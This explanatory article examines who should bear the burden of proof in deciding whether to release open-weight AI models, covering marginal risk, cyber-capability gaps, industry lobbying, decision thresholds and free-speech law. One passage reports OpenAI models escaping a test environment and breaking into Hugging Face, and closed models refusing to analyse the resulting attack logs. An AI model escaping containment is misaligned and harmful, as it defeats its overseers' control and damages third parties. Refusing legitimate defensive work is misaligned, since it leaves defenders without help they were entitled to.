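# Burden of proof and standards of evidence in judging the risks of open-weight AI models

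## Open-weight models, marginal risk and the dispute over proof

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. The weights are the numbers that turn a user's input into the model's output, and the largest models have trillions of them. During training, computers process vast amounts of text and other data and gradually adjust the weights to improve the output. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of training a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars, but copying the finished weights costs almost nothing.

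Governments, companies and researchers disagree over whether developers should publish the weights of their most capable models. Nobody can take back weights that others have already copied, and the most serious harms that people fear from their release, such as attacks on critical computer networks or help with biological weapons, lie mostly in the future. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether a developer must prove that a release is safe or a government must prove that it is dangerous.

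### What a developer gives up

Most of the best-known AI products are closed. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their leading models on computers they control, and customers send requests over the internet. Some companies also let customers adjust a model without giving them the weights. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights. This usually falls short of open source in the software sense, because developers rarely publish the training data and code. None of the sixteen notable open releases covered in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) came with the account of its training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

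The weights alone are very useful to the people who download them. A hospital can run a model on its own machines and keep its patients' records there. Developers can adapt a model to a language too small to interest a large company, and scientists can study its inner workings. Open models can also do work that closed models refuse. In July 2026 OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), commercial closed models refused on security grounds to analyse the attack logs, so Hugging Face used open models that it could run itself.

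Releasing a model's weights also means the developer loses much of its control over the model. When requests pass through a company's own servers, its staff can look for signs of misuse, close an account, tighten a filter or take the model down. An open-weight model may be running on someone else's laptop or rented server, where by default the developer can't see how it is used. The developer can ask hosting sites to remove the files, which deters casual users, but anyone who already has a copy can keep it and pass it on. Users can also remove a model's built-in safeguards.

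In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and restored the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that OpenAI had no such remedy for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month.

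### Marginal risk

A model could help somebody do harm, as could a library or a search engine, so the useful quantity for a decision about release is how much the model adds to what is already available.

The marginal risk of releasing an open-weight model is the risk the release adds beyond what people could already do with existing models, tools and information. For comparison, a hardware shop that starts selling bolt cutters adds little to the risk of bicycle theft if five other shops in town already stock them, but much more if no other shop does.

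The idea became established in the debate through *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024). Bommasani, Kapoor and others had already recommended the comparison in a policy brief, which is summarised in *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024). *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* turned it into a six-step procedure. An analyst first names the threat and the people who would carry it out, such as criminals who send fraudulent emails. The analyst then identifies the risk that exists without open models (such emails are already common) and the defences that exist without them (spam filters). The fourth step is to present evidence of how much risk open models add. The last two are to assess how hard it would be to defend against the added risk, and to state the assumptions and uncertainties behind the analysis.

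Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers had long had other tools and defenders could use the new ones too. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people. Open image models let people without special skills produce pictures of a particular person, they run on an ordinary laptop, and there were already victims. The first judgment is now dated, because it explicitly assumed that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders, and the cyber abilities of the best models jumped in 2026.

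They also scored seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, against the six steps, and found six of the studies incomplete. They noted that an incomplete study might still be sound, but could not show on its own that open models had increased the risk to society.

Uplift, a narrower term that often appears beside marginal risk, is the increase in a person's ability to do harm that comes from using a model. Researchers can measure it, at least roughly, by giving one group a model and the internet and another group the internet alone, then comparing how far each gets with a task. Marginal risk also depends on how many people would try, what else they would need, and how well everyone else could defend themselves. Even a large uplift may add little risk if the task was never the main obstacle. A small uplift may add a lot of risk if a great many people receive it.

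The size of a model's marginal risk depends on what the model is compared with. Kapoor and colleagues allow comparisons with web search, other existing technology, or the same model behind a company's controls. Almost any new release seems to add little risk when compared with last month's open models, but Bengio and colleagues warn that increases which seem acceptable one at a time can compound. For example, if each of ten releases raises a risk by 10 per cent over the one before, the risk ends up about 2.6 times as high as it began.

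### One gap in the evidence, two conclusions

When nobody has measured a capable new model's marginal risk well, both sides can appeal to the lack of evidence. A releaser, meaning a developer who publishes weights or someone who argues for publication, can argue that the benefits are plain and that the model should be released unless somebody shows that it adds to the danger. A restrictor, meaning a government or other party that would delay, condition or forbid publication, can argue that the model should be withheld until somebody shows that it is safe, because release cannot be reversed.

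Both sides have read the evidence correctly. They disagree about what should happen by default if nobody proves anything, and so about who carries the burden of proof and loses when the evidence is inconclusive. More research may narrow the gaps in the evidence, but somebody has to decide in the meantime, and doing nothing is one of the options. Bengio and colleagues call the policymaker's version of this problem the "evidence dilemma": early action can entrench measures that do not work, and waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed.

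The method of Kapoor and colleagues cannot settle the dispute over proof, and they did not propose it for that purpose. They acknowledge that it cannot weigh the benefits of a release against its risks or account for dangers that nobody has yet thought of. Both sides can use it. The lack of studies showing marginal risk is an argument for release only to people who already think that those who favor restrictions should have produced such studies.

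### Open models in late 2026

The question matters more because some open models are capable. Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that most of these are Chinese, including Z.ai's GLM series, DeepSeek's models and Alibaba's Qwen. The strongest open model at the start of December 2026 was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured each open model's lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a general index of ability. By that measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the frontier on 3 December, and Amazon's Ergo, the strongest American open model, was 177 days behind.

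General ability is at best a rough guide to risk. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published a direct measurement of hacking ability. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that leading open models are 4 to 7 months behind the closed frontier, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025.

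The two ends of that range come from different tests. On 70 short tasks, each testing a particular hacking skill, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. AISI also had models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which it thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far in this attack as a closed model nearly seven months older. AISI gives this result less weight because it draws on fewer tests and doesn't show whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or long-range planning. The simulated network had no active defenders, which makes it easier to attack than many real targets. But AISI did not try to get the best possible performance from the open models, so it probably underrated them slightly.

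AISI sees the gap as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to repair their systems before similar abilities become available without safeguards. It does not promise that the gap will hold. In April 2026, two closed models made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever recorded, and the July estimate does not predict when, or whether, open models will repeat them. Barry's later analysis, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, ranks Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 as the top open model. Its higher estimate of the gap is not evidence that the gap has widened again, because Barry used a different measure.

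Both sides can accept the same measurements and still disagree, because supporters of release can cite the size of the capability gap and supporters of restriction can cite how few months it represents. CAISI, the American government's counterpart to AISI, also tested GLM-5.2. It judged the model probably the most capable open-weight model at hacking when it was released, but still significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. This is compatible with the British finding, because the frontier moves fast enough for a lag of a few months to mean a large difference in capability. That same July, Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reported on a joint British and American study in which Kimi K3, another leading open model, scored 32.2 per cent against an average of 76.2 for top American models.

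Moonshot has since adopted a limit of its own. Before it published Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, it removed hacking-related material from the training data, and it says it aims not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the filtering lowered the model's score on Moonshot's own hacking test from 90.5 per cent to 81.0, still better than its predecessor. Moonshot's limit is a marginal-risk rule, and a lenient one, because the "absolute frontier" includes closed models. If the developers of closed models restrict access and record who uses them, releasing open weights with the same capability adds risk even though the capability already exists.

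### The July 2026 letter and Anthropic's reply

The dispute became public in the summer of 2026, when parts of the Trump administration were considering restrictions on Chinese open models. On 24 July a group of companies led by Microsoft published a letter defending open weights. It had 77 signatories at first, according to PPC Land, and 235 by 2 August, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026). Nvidia, Meta and Palantir were among the first to sign. Google, OpenAI and Amazon also signed, but Anthropic did not.

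Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) concedes that developers lose control of model weights once they release them, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. Its signatories deny that this justifies prohibition. They argue that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of comparable strength, and that closed models can suffer breaches or fail in ways that outsiders never detect. They ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" and favour protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". This standard places a high burden of proof on those who want restrictions, because a harm that has not happened yet is hard to demonstrate.

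Anthropic replied on 27 July under the name of its chief executive, Dario Amodei. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban, and called open-weight models a public good so long as they lack dangerous capabilities. He wants mandatory tests before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, covering cyber and biological risks and the model's own tendency to misbehave. He thinks the tests would have to be global to work. He doubts that wide access favours defenders, least of all in biology, where an attacker might need only common materials while a defence could take years. He wrote that such questions should be "empirically answered by rigorous pre-release testing, not assumed in advance". His proposal would require developers to produce evidence before they release a model, but he does not say how bad a result would have to be to stop a release.

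Commercial interest partly explains which companies signed. Nvidia sells more chips when there are more models to run, Axios observed. Anthropic and OpenAI depend on selling access to models that only they hold. But OpenAI and Google both signed, so commercial interest does not predict every company's position.

Not everyone who expects harm from open-weight models wants to act before it occurs. Astral Codex Ten's August 2026 essay *Open Questions On Open Weights* predicts that criminals will use open models for hacking and that governments will then clamp down. It still recommends waiting for that first harm, on the grounds that early action would use up too much political goodwill and that the first harms would be survivable.

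The United States currently allows the release of open-weight models by default. Washington "debated a ban and declined it", according to Mozilla's chief technology officer, and as of August the White House's voluntary scheme for reviewing the cyber risks of new models reportedly left out open ones (The Next Web, *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*). Lobbying continues, and on 2 December Dille (2026) reported a new appeal to lawmakers from the Business Software Alliance in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*.

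### The questions in dispute

Who should have to prove what before a developer publishes a model, or before a government blocks its release? How probable must a danger be to justify a restriction, and does the answer change when the possible harm is very large or the release cannot be undone? Some of the hardest questions concern evidence about events that have not happened. It is hard to say how much reassurance to take from a study that finds no clear effect, or from a year without a disaster. Experts offer forecasts that nobody can yet check, and officials sometimes cite findings they will not publish. A practical question is whether the two sides could agree beforehand on the evidence that would trigger a restriction, and then keep to that agreement.

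## What a burden of proof is and how a standard of proof is set

A dispute about the burden of proof for open-weight models may be about any of four questions: who must supply evidence, who loses if the evidence is inconclusive, how strong the evidence must be, and what happens if nobody proves anything. Courts have rules for all four, and a criminal trial shows how they differ.

The duty to supply evidence is the burden of production. A prosecutor who offers no evidence loses before the defence has to reply. The burden of persuasion, which lawyers now usually mean by "burden of proof", determines who loses if the evidence does not settle the question after both sides have finished. In a criminal trial both burdens fall mostly on the prosecution, but the law can split them. In many places a defendant who pleads self-defence has to offer some evidence of it, and the prosecution then has to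 disprove it.

The standard of proof is how probable a claim must be for the side with the burden of proof to win. Criminal courts require proof beyond a reasonable doubt and avoid putting a number on it, though scholars often assume 90 or 95 per cent for the sake of discussion. In most civil suits the claim only has to be more likely than not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* puts an intermediate American standard, "clear and convincing evidence", at perhaps 75 to 80 per cent. Courts use this standard for serious civil decisions, such as whether to commit someone to hospital against their will. The difference between standards can decide a case. In 1995 a jury acquitted O.J. Simpson of murder, and a victim's family later won a civil suit against him.

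The default is what happens if nobody proves anything. In a criminal trial, the defendant goes free. The burden of persuasion usually falls on whoever wants to change the default, but while a decision is pending, a temporary default can favor the side that carries the burden. A court may hold a suspect in jail until the trial even though the prosecution carries the burden. A regulator could likewise delay a model's release for sixty days while trying to prove that the model is dangerous.

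| | Who must supply evidence | Who loses if it is inconclusive | How strong it must be | What happens if nobody proves anything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal trial | Mostly the prosecution | The prosecution | Beyond a reasonable doubt | The defendant goes free |
| Civil suit | Mostly the plaintiff | The plaintiff | More likely than not | The defendant pays nothing |
| Drug approval | The manufacturer | The manufacturer | Enough to show that the benefits justify the harms | The drug stays off the market |
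| Open-weight release, United States today | Whoever wants a restriction | Whoever wants a restriction | Not fixed | The developer may publish |
| Open-weight release, Anthropic's proposal | The developer | Not stated | Not stated | No release without tests |

Anthropic's proposal would put the burden of production, the duty to provide evidence, on developers. This is different from requiring them to prove that a model is safe. A government could require developers to test a model and still have to show that the results were bad enough to justify stopping its release.

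In *Burden of Proof*, an article on how strict standards of proof should be, Kaplow (2012) treats the default outcome as little more than a way to break ties. That is reasonable if a tribunal rules on every case, but no tribunal rules on each new open-weight model, so the default may govern most releases.

### The cost of each mistake

Kaplow suspects that civil courts settled on a 50 per cent threshold largely because it is the obvious number to pick. Doctors, by contrast, may recommend a cheap, safe vitamin on a small chance that it will help, but they want to be almost certain of a diagnosis before they start a dangerous cancer treatment. The probability that justifies acting depends on how bad each possible mistake would be.

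The same reasoning gives a threshold for restricting a model. Let *p* be the probability that releasing the model would cause serious added harm. Let *L* be the harm people suffer if a harmful model is released, and *B* the benefit they lose if a harmless one is restricted. Correct decisions count as zero loss.

Releasing the model then has an expected cost of *p* × *L*. Restricting it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *B*, because the restriction is a mistake only if the model is harmless. Restriction is the cheaper choice when

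*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *B*,

which rearranges to

*p* > *B* / (*B* + *L*).

If the two mistakes are equally bad (*L* = *B*), the threshold is 50 per cent. It falls to 10 per cent if a wrongful release is nine times as bad as a wrongful restriction (*L* = 9*B*), and to 1 per cent if it is ninety-nine times as bad (*L* = 99*B*).

Legal theorists have used this kind of formula for decades. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Legal Concept of Evidence* credits an early version to a 1968 article by John Kaplan, who applied it to verdicts. In a criminal trial, convicting an innocent person is usually worse than acquitting a guilty one. If it is nine times as bad, the threshold for conviction is a 90 per cent probability of guilt. Günther (2026), in *Bayesian Decision Theory Can Guide Legal Factfinding*, uses a ratio of ten to one for murder and gets a threshold of about 91 per cent.

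Two people can agree about *p* and still disagree about whether to restrict a model if they differ on how much the harm would cost. Suppose that both put the chance of serious harm at 5 per cent, and that wrongly restricting the model would cost $1 billion in lost benefits. Restriction then has an expected cost of $950 million. If the harm would cost $9 billion, release has an expected cost of $450 million and is the better choice. If the harm would cost $99 billion, release has an expected cost of $4.95 billion and restriction is better.

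Much of the argument over whether there is "enough evidence" against open-weight models is about *L* and *B*. If the July letter's standard of "demonstrated" harm means something like 95 per cent, the formula supports it only if a wrongful restriction does 19 times as much harm as a wrongful release. The signatories' point about defenders is a reason to think *B* is large. The Astral Codex Ten essay's case for waiting relies on both a higher *B*, because a wrongful restriction would lose political goodwill, and a lower *L*, because the first harms would be survivable. Amodei's worry about biological attacks implies a much higher *L*.

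The formula leaves out another possible reason for a high standard. Kaplow observes that demanding strong evidence makes it harder for a government to abuse its power against political opponents. Someone who distrusts the officials estimating *p* might want a higher standard for the same reason.

The threshold depends on the ratio of *L* to *B*, so high stakes alone do not lower it. If both become a thousand times larger, the threshold stays the same. Kaplow makes this point about criminal trials, where lawyers often justify the strict standard by the seriousness of a conviction, although wrongly acquitting a murderer is serious too. A restrictor therefore has the harder task of arguing that *L* is large compared with *B*, not just that it is large.

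*L* should include only the harm that a restriction would prevent. Kaplow's basic analysis assumes that prohibitions work perfectly and cost nothing to enforce, but another developer may publish a similar model a few months later. If *L* appears to be 9*B* but a restriction would prevent only a third of that harm, the effective *L* is 3*B* and the threshold rises from 10 to 25 per cent. The benefits of a harmful model's good uses should also be subtracted from *L*. *B* depends on the restriction and is usually smaller for a two-month delay than for a ban, so weaker evidence can justify a delay.

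A threshold of 10 per cent would be alarming in a criminal court. Günther criticises some rival theories under which a judge could have to convict a defendant who is probably innocent, and his own threshold never falls below one half. But refusing permission is different from punishing someone. Kaplow distinguishes judgments about past acts from decisions about future conduct, such as granting licences, approving drugs and permitting mergers, and finds that the right threshold for future conduct could be almost any level. An examiner should want more assurance about someone who will drive a lorry carrying hazardous chemicals than about an ordinary motorist. A drug regulator might approve a medicine that helps fewer than half of patients, if those it helps benefit dramatically and its side effects are mild.

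A low threshold leads to many mistaken restrictions. Of ten models that only just reach a 10 per cent threshold, nine on average would have done no serious harm. Strict approval rules also affect what companies choose to develop, as Kaplow notes of pharmaceutical research. If developers expect refusals and stop building open-weight models, *B* should also include the value of the models they never build.

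### Who decides how much evidence is enough

Choosing values for *L* and *B* is a moral and political task. Some philosophers argue that scientists must also make such choices when they estimate *p*. Their argument is based on inductive risk, the chance of being wrong when accepting or rejecting a hypothesis.

In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Rudner (1953) gave a well-known argument that scientists must make value judgments as part of their work. They accept and reject hypotheses, but evidence never makes a hypothesis completely certain, so they must judge whether the evidence is strong enough. How strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner would demand much more confidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects.

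Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, rejected the first step. He thought that scientists should report how probable a hypothesis is and let others decide whether to accept it. Suppose that tests on a sample make it probable that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. A doctor must decide whether to inoculate a child with it, and a vet whether to inoculate a pet monkey. The probability might be high enough for the monkey but not for the child, so a scientist can serve both the doctor and the vet by reporting the probability, but not by declaring the batch safe or unsafe. Jeffrey's advice implies that evaluators of open-weight models should estimate *p* and leave *L* and *B* to the public's representatives.

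Rudner had anticipated this reply. He wrote that a scientist who reports a probability of 90 per cent has already accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 90 per cent. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept that hypothesis either, but he considered the objection one of the most serious against his view.

Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, raised the more practical difficulty that by the time an official receives a probability, scientists have made many smaller choices that pushed it up or down. Douglas's main example is a study published in 1978 by toxicologists at Dow Chemical, who dosed rats with dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants, for two years and then looked for tumours. Pathologists have since re-examined the slides of the female rats' livers twice, with different results. In the second re-examination, which the paper industry requested in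 1990, seven pathologists could not agree on how to classify the slides and decided by majority vote. Maine relaxed its dioxin rules as a result.

A pathologist who classifies every borderline growth as harmless will make dioxin look safer than it is, and one who classifies them all as cancer will make it look more dangerous. Hiding the doses from the pathologists would not have solved this problem, because most of the borderline cases came from heavily dosed rats, whose livers had other visible damage. The choice of statistical test is not neutral either, because for a study of a given size, a stricter test produces fewer false alarms but misses more real effects. Larger studies reduce both errors, but Douglas cites a cost of about $3 million for a single two-year cancer study with 200 rats.

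People who test AI models face similar choices. AISI made one in July when it accepted results below the open models' best performance at hacking. An evaluator who leaves a model's safeguards in place tends to find less danger than one who removes them first.

Jeffrey's division of labour still makes sense for the largest choice, because skill at testing models gives nobody special authority to decide how many lost medical uses are worth one prevented attack. But estimates of *p* will contain some of the evaluators' own judgments about which errors matter more, and officials can allow for those judgments only if the evaluators disclose them. Disclosure may not remove the problem. Steele concludes in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* that science advisers have to make such judgments for practical reasons, and Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019) argue in *Inductive Risk,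 Science, and Values* that research involves trade-offs that no formal method can resolve.

### When nobody knows the probability

If everybody agreed on *p*, *L* and *B*, officials would compare *p* with the threshold, and the burden of persuasion would decide only exact ties. For a new model, though, estimates of *p* usually span a wide range. Suppose the threshold is 10 per cent and competent analysts give estimates from 2 to 30 per cent. Nobody has shown whether the risk is above or below the threshold, so the developer may publish if the restrictor carries the burden, but must keep the model private if the releaser carries it.

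Jeffrey knew that many statisticians thought no number could be justified in some cases. He considered the statistician Abraham Wald's minimax rule, which does not use *p*. Under this rule, a decision-maker compares the worst outcome of each option and picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. For a model release, the worst outcomes are *L* and *B*, so the decision-maker would restrict the model whenever *L* is larger than *B*, however unlikely the harm. Jeffrey called this "the counsel of extreme conservatism or pessimism". He accepted that such caution is sometimes wise, but said that nobody had explained when, a problem the precautionary principle shares.

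Records of similar cases can narrow the range, but somebody has to decide which cases are similar. Legal scholars call this the reference class problem and often illustrate it with a bus accident. A bus injures a man at night, and he can't tell which company owns it. The Blue Bus Company runs 75 per cent of the buses in town, but its share of the buses on that street, or at that hour, might be quite different. A new open-weight model also belongs to several groups. Catastrophes look extremely rare among all the open-weight models ever published, but there is very little history to count for models that can carry out a long attack on a computer network by themselves.

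Most lawyers would not hold the Blue Bus Company liable solely because it has 75 per cent of the market, even though that figure exceeds the civil standard. This reluctance is a poor guide to decisions about future conduct. Kaplow argues that ignoring how common harm is among similar applicants would lead to bad licensing decisions, just as ignoring how common a disease is would lead to bad diagnoses. An official may therefore use the record of similar models, but has to justify which models count as similar.

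Gathering evidence is also expensive, and Hay and Spier (1997) argue that a well-placed burden of proof can minimise what the parties spend on it. That is a reason to ask for evidence from whoever can produce it most cheaply. For a model's abilities before release, this is nearly always the developer, who has the weights and the training records. Outside researchers can test the model freely once the weights are public, but that is too late to inform the release decision. A government may know more about which criminals or hostile states would use the model, and what they still lack. A rule could require the developer to report what the model can do and the government to report who might misuse it. The rule would still need to specify who loses if the two reports do not settle the question.

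Who bears the burden of proof affects how much evidence anybody will gather, because the side without the burden wins when the evidence is thin. A developer in that position has little reason to run a test that might go badly, and a government has little reason to pay for studies or to tell developers what result would satisfy it.

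## The argument that those who would restrict must show high risk

American developers can currently publish a model's weights without proving anything to the government. People who want to keep it that way mainly argue that general-purpose technologies are lawful unless there is good reason to restrict them. They say that restricting open-weight models would certainly do some harm, while the evidence that the models will cause a catastrophe is weak. They conclude that a government should need evidence above some minimum level of confidence before it restricts the models.

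AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) makes nearly this argument. Its author, Ben Brooks, studies AI legislation at Harvard and used to lead public policy at Stability AI, the company behind the image model Stable Diffusion. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2024), an American civil-liberties group, earlier made a more cautious version in comments to a Commerce Department agency that was preparing a report on open models.

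### Lawful by default

Brooks wants regulators to permit powerful open models by default and restrict one only if it poses an unacceptable risk that nobody can reduce at lower cost. He thinks governments treat other versatile technologies this way, and that people would not accept limits on groceries, electricity or the web without compelling evidence of harm. He makes an exception for technology designed for crime or with no plausible lawful use. For example, courts have held developers liable for piracy software, and export controls cover some hacking tools.

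But governments keep many useful products off the market until someone shows they are safe. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, use three of them as models for licensing AI. American regulators certify an aircraft's design and separately approve its production. They review a drug after laboratory and human trials, and they require one permit to build a nuclear reactor and another to run it. Electricity, one of Brooks's examples, therefore sometimes comes from a plant that needed permission in advance. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a similar default for AI, under which developers would have to show that a model is safe before releasing it more openly.

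Dries Buytaert, who founded the open-source publishing system Drupal, once wanted a regulator for software like the one for drugs. In *Responsibility follows control*, Buytaert (2026) explains that he changed his mind because regulators approve a drug for particular uses, while a general-purpose model has many. He now prefers the comparison with cars, for which the government sets safety standards, manufacturers certify that their cars meet them, and drivers have to pass a test.

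That is a good answer to the drug comparison, but it still places some obligation on the manufacturer. A carmaker can also recall a faulty car, which a developer cannot do with published weights.

Both sides can cite the creation of the Federal Aviation Administration, which followed a 1956 collision over the Grand Canyon, the deadliest air accident up to that time. Those who favour release could use it as an example of stricter control following demonstrated harm. Mark and Scher, who favour restricting dangerous models, cite it as a warning because they doubt that society could recover from the first disaster caused by a sufficiently capable AI.

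### What a restriction costs

The claim about costs relies heavily on evidence about ordinary open-source software. CDT cites a finding that 96 per cent of code bases contain some, and a Harvard Business School estimate that companies would have to spend 3.5 times as much on software without it. Brooks adds that by August 2025 developers had shared more than 160,000 adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen models and 140,000 of Meta's Llama.

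Restricting open weights would also hinder safety research. CDT describes a study of racial bias in which language models judged people more harshly when they wrote in African American English. The researchers could not run all their tests on GPT-4, because OpenAI did not give outsiders enough access to it.

A rule can burden open models without banning them. A developer who keeps control of a model can comply with export controls or a liability law more easily than one who has released the weights. Brooks fears that such rules would leave everyone dependent on a few large companies.

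These losses are real, but their size is uncertain. Brooks concedes that the benefits of open models are not guaranteed, and CDT concedes that the history of open-source software does not guarantee similar benefits from AI. Supporters of release ask supporters of restriction to count only the harm a new model adds to what people can already do. To be consistent, they should count as the loss from a restriction only the benefit the new model would have added to existing open ones. A hospital that can't download the best new model can still run one from a few months earlier. The loss may be greater for someone defending a computer network, because a few months' difference in ability could decide whether an attack succeeds.

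The certain losses from restriction may also be easier to repair than the uncertain losses from release. A government that wrongly delays a model can lift the restriction and could compensate the developer, but nobody can compensate the people who die in a deliberately caused pandemic. Whoever caused the pandemic also could not pay for the damage. Some losses from restriction are just as final, such as the death of a patient whom a better model would have helped to treat, but they still have to be weighed against the losses from release.

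### Evidence that ages

Brooks took most of his evidence about catastrophic harm from the 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*. The report found that experts disagreed widely about the chance of losing control of AI. It also found that it was unclear how AI affects the balance between cyber attackers and defenders, and how much practical help it would give someone trying to make a pandemic pathogen.

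CDT had reached similar conclusions in March 2024. It thought the main obstacles to a biological attack were materials and logistics rather than information, and cited a finding by Microsoft and OpenAI that hackers were using AI as "another productivity tool". It also complained that some papers on AI and bioweapons mostly cited one another, which is a fair reason to discount them, since repeating a guess adds no evidence for it.

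This evidence is badly out of date on hacking, because models became much better at it during 2026. Buytaert wrote that, as of July 2026, he had seen no public evidence of an open model that made mass-casualty harm much easier, but that such a model was "just a matter of time".

Anyone who argues from a lack of evidence of risk has to keep checking whether any has appeared, because a decision to publish weights stays in effect long after the evidence behind it is out of date. Users can retrain a model after its release or connect it to better tools, and Brooks acknowledges that modifications can expose or amplify dangerous abilities.

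### Does low confidence mean low risk?

Brooks justifies his minimum level of confidence on the grounds that risk is "a product" of the probability of harm, its consequences and the confidence in those estimates. Taken literally, this means multiplying the probability and size of the harm by a third number that shrinks as the evidence gets worse.

Expected harm is *p* × *L*, the probability of serious harm times its size. An analyst who is unsure of *p* should use the average of its possible values, weighted by how likely each one is. Suppose that evaluators have studied one model thoroughly and put its chance of causing serious harm at 5 per cent. They have barely studied another, and think its chance is equally likely to be 1 per cent or 9 per cent. The average is again 5 per cent, so for the same *L* the two models have the same expected harm, even though lower confidence about the second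 gives it a wider range of possible values.

If a regulator then halved its estimate of the second model's risk because the evidence was poor, that model would look safer than the first only because nobody had studied it properly. Under that rule, a developer could make a model look safer by cancelling tests.

Low confidence in a study can also lower expected harm by moving an analyst's estimate back towards what the analyst believed beforehand, though it raises the estimate if that earlier belief was higher than the study's figure. Suppose that an unreliable study puts the danger at 10 per cent, while experience with similar models suggests 0.1 per cent. If the analyst gives the study a fifth of the weight, the estimate is about 2 per cent (0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 2.08), and Brooks would be right to discount the study. But if an equally unreliable study found no danger, and experience suggested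 3 per cent, the same weighting would give 2.4 per cent. Brooks himself writes that the risks of a frontier model may be "novel and unfamiliar", so experience with older models is a weak reason to start from a low number.

Anyone who discounts risks for low confidence would have to discount benefits too. For example, Brooks's warning that closed models could lead to "digital feudalism" is also a projection.

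A wide range of estimates makes testing more valuable. If a wrongful release would cost $93 billion and a wrongful restriction $7 billion, the threshold for restriction is a 7 per cent risk. Both models, at 5 per cent, fall below it and should be released. Further tests of the well-studied model would not change that decision. For the other model, there is an even chance that a perfect test would reveal a risk of 9 per cent. Restriction would then have an expected cost of $6.37 billion, against $8.37 billion for release. The test would save $2 billion half the time, so it is worth up to $1 billion.

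Brooks's minimum makes more sense as the safeguard against abuse of power that Kaplow describes than as a fact about risk. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, describes a recent example. After Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or for spying on Americans, the government designated the company a "supply chain risk". EFF calls this retaliation, and a court blocked the sanctions with a preliminary injunction.

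### Prior restraint and computer code

American free-speech law already contains a safeguard of this kind. A prior restraint is a government order that forbids a publication before it appears. Courts presume that such orders violate the First Amendment, and the government has a heavy burden to justify one.

The leading case is *New York Times v. United States* (1971), in which the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote in a separate opinion that he could not say publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. Mark and Scher treat those words as the legal test. A forecast that a model will probably help a terrorist within two years would fail that test. The government has occasionally succeeded in blocking publication. In *United States v.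 The Progressive* (1979), a judge blocked an article about the hydrogen bomb.

Software came into First Amendment law through Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley who wrote an encryption program in the 1990s. Export rules required him to get the State Department's permission to publish it, and the department refused. Bernstein sued and won, in a case that Rozenshtein (2024) recounts in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*. In 1999 a panel of appeal judges agreed that his source code was speech, because cryptographers use code to explain ideas as mathematicians use equations. The panel expressly left object code, the ones and zeros that a machine runs, out of its ruling. The appeals court then withdrew the opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, and the government settled before they ruled. The famous precedent for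 "code is speech" therefore has no legal force, although other courts have followed its reasoning.

Courts have not always given programmers much protection. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that source code was protected speech but applied a more lenient test than the one for prior restraints, because the government was regulating what the code did. Even under that test, the government had to show that the harms were "real, not merely conjectural". The court sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules passed. In 2001 a third court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but still upheld an order against distributing it.

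### Are weights speech?

Rozenshtein thinks model weights fall outside this protection. People write source code partly for other people to read, but even an expert can't read billions of numbers and learn what a model does. Weights are mainly used to make a machine act. He borrows a comparison from the legal scholar Orin Kerr, who observed that handing someone a padlock may be the best way to explain how it works, but that doesn't make the padlock speech. Rozenshtein allows some exceptions. A restriction on weights might violate users' rights if it kept them from using models at all, and somebody might publish weights as a political protest.

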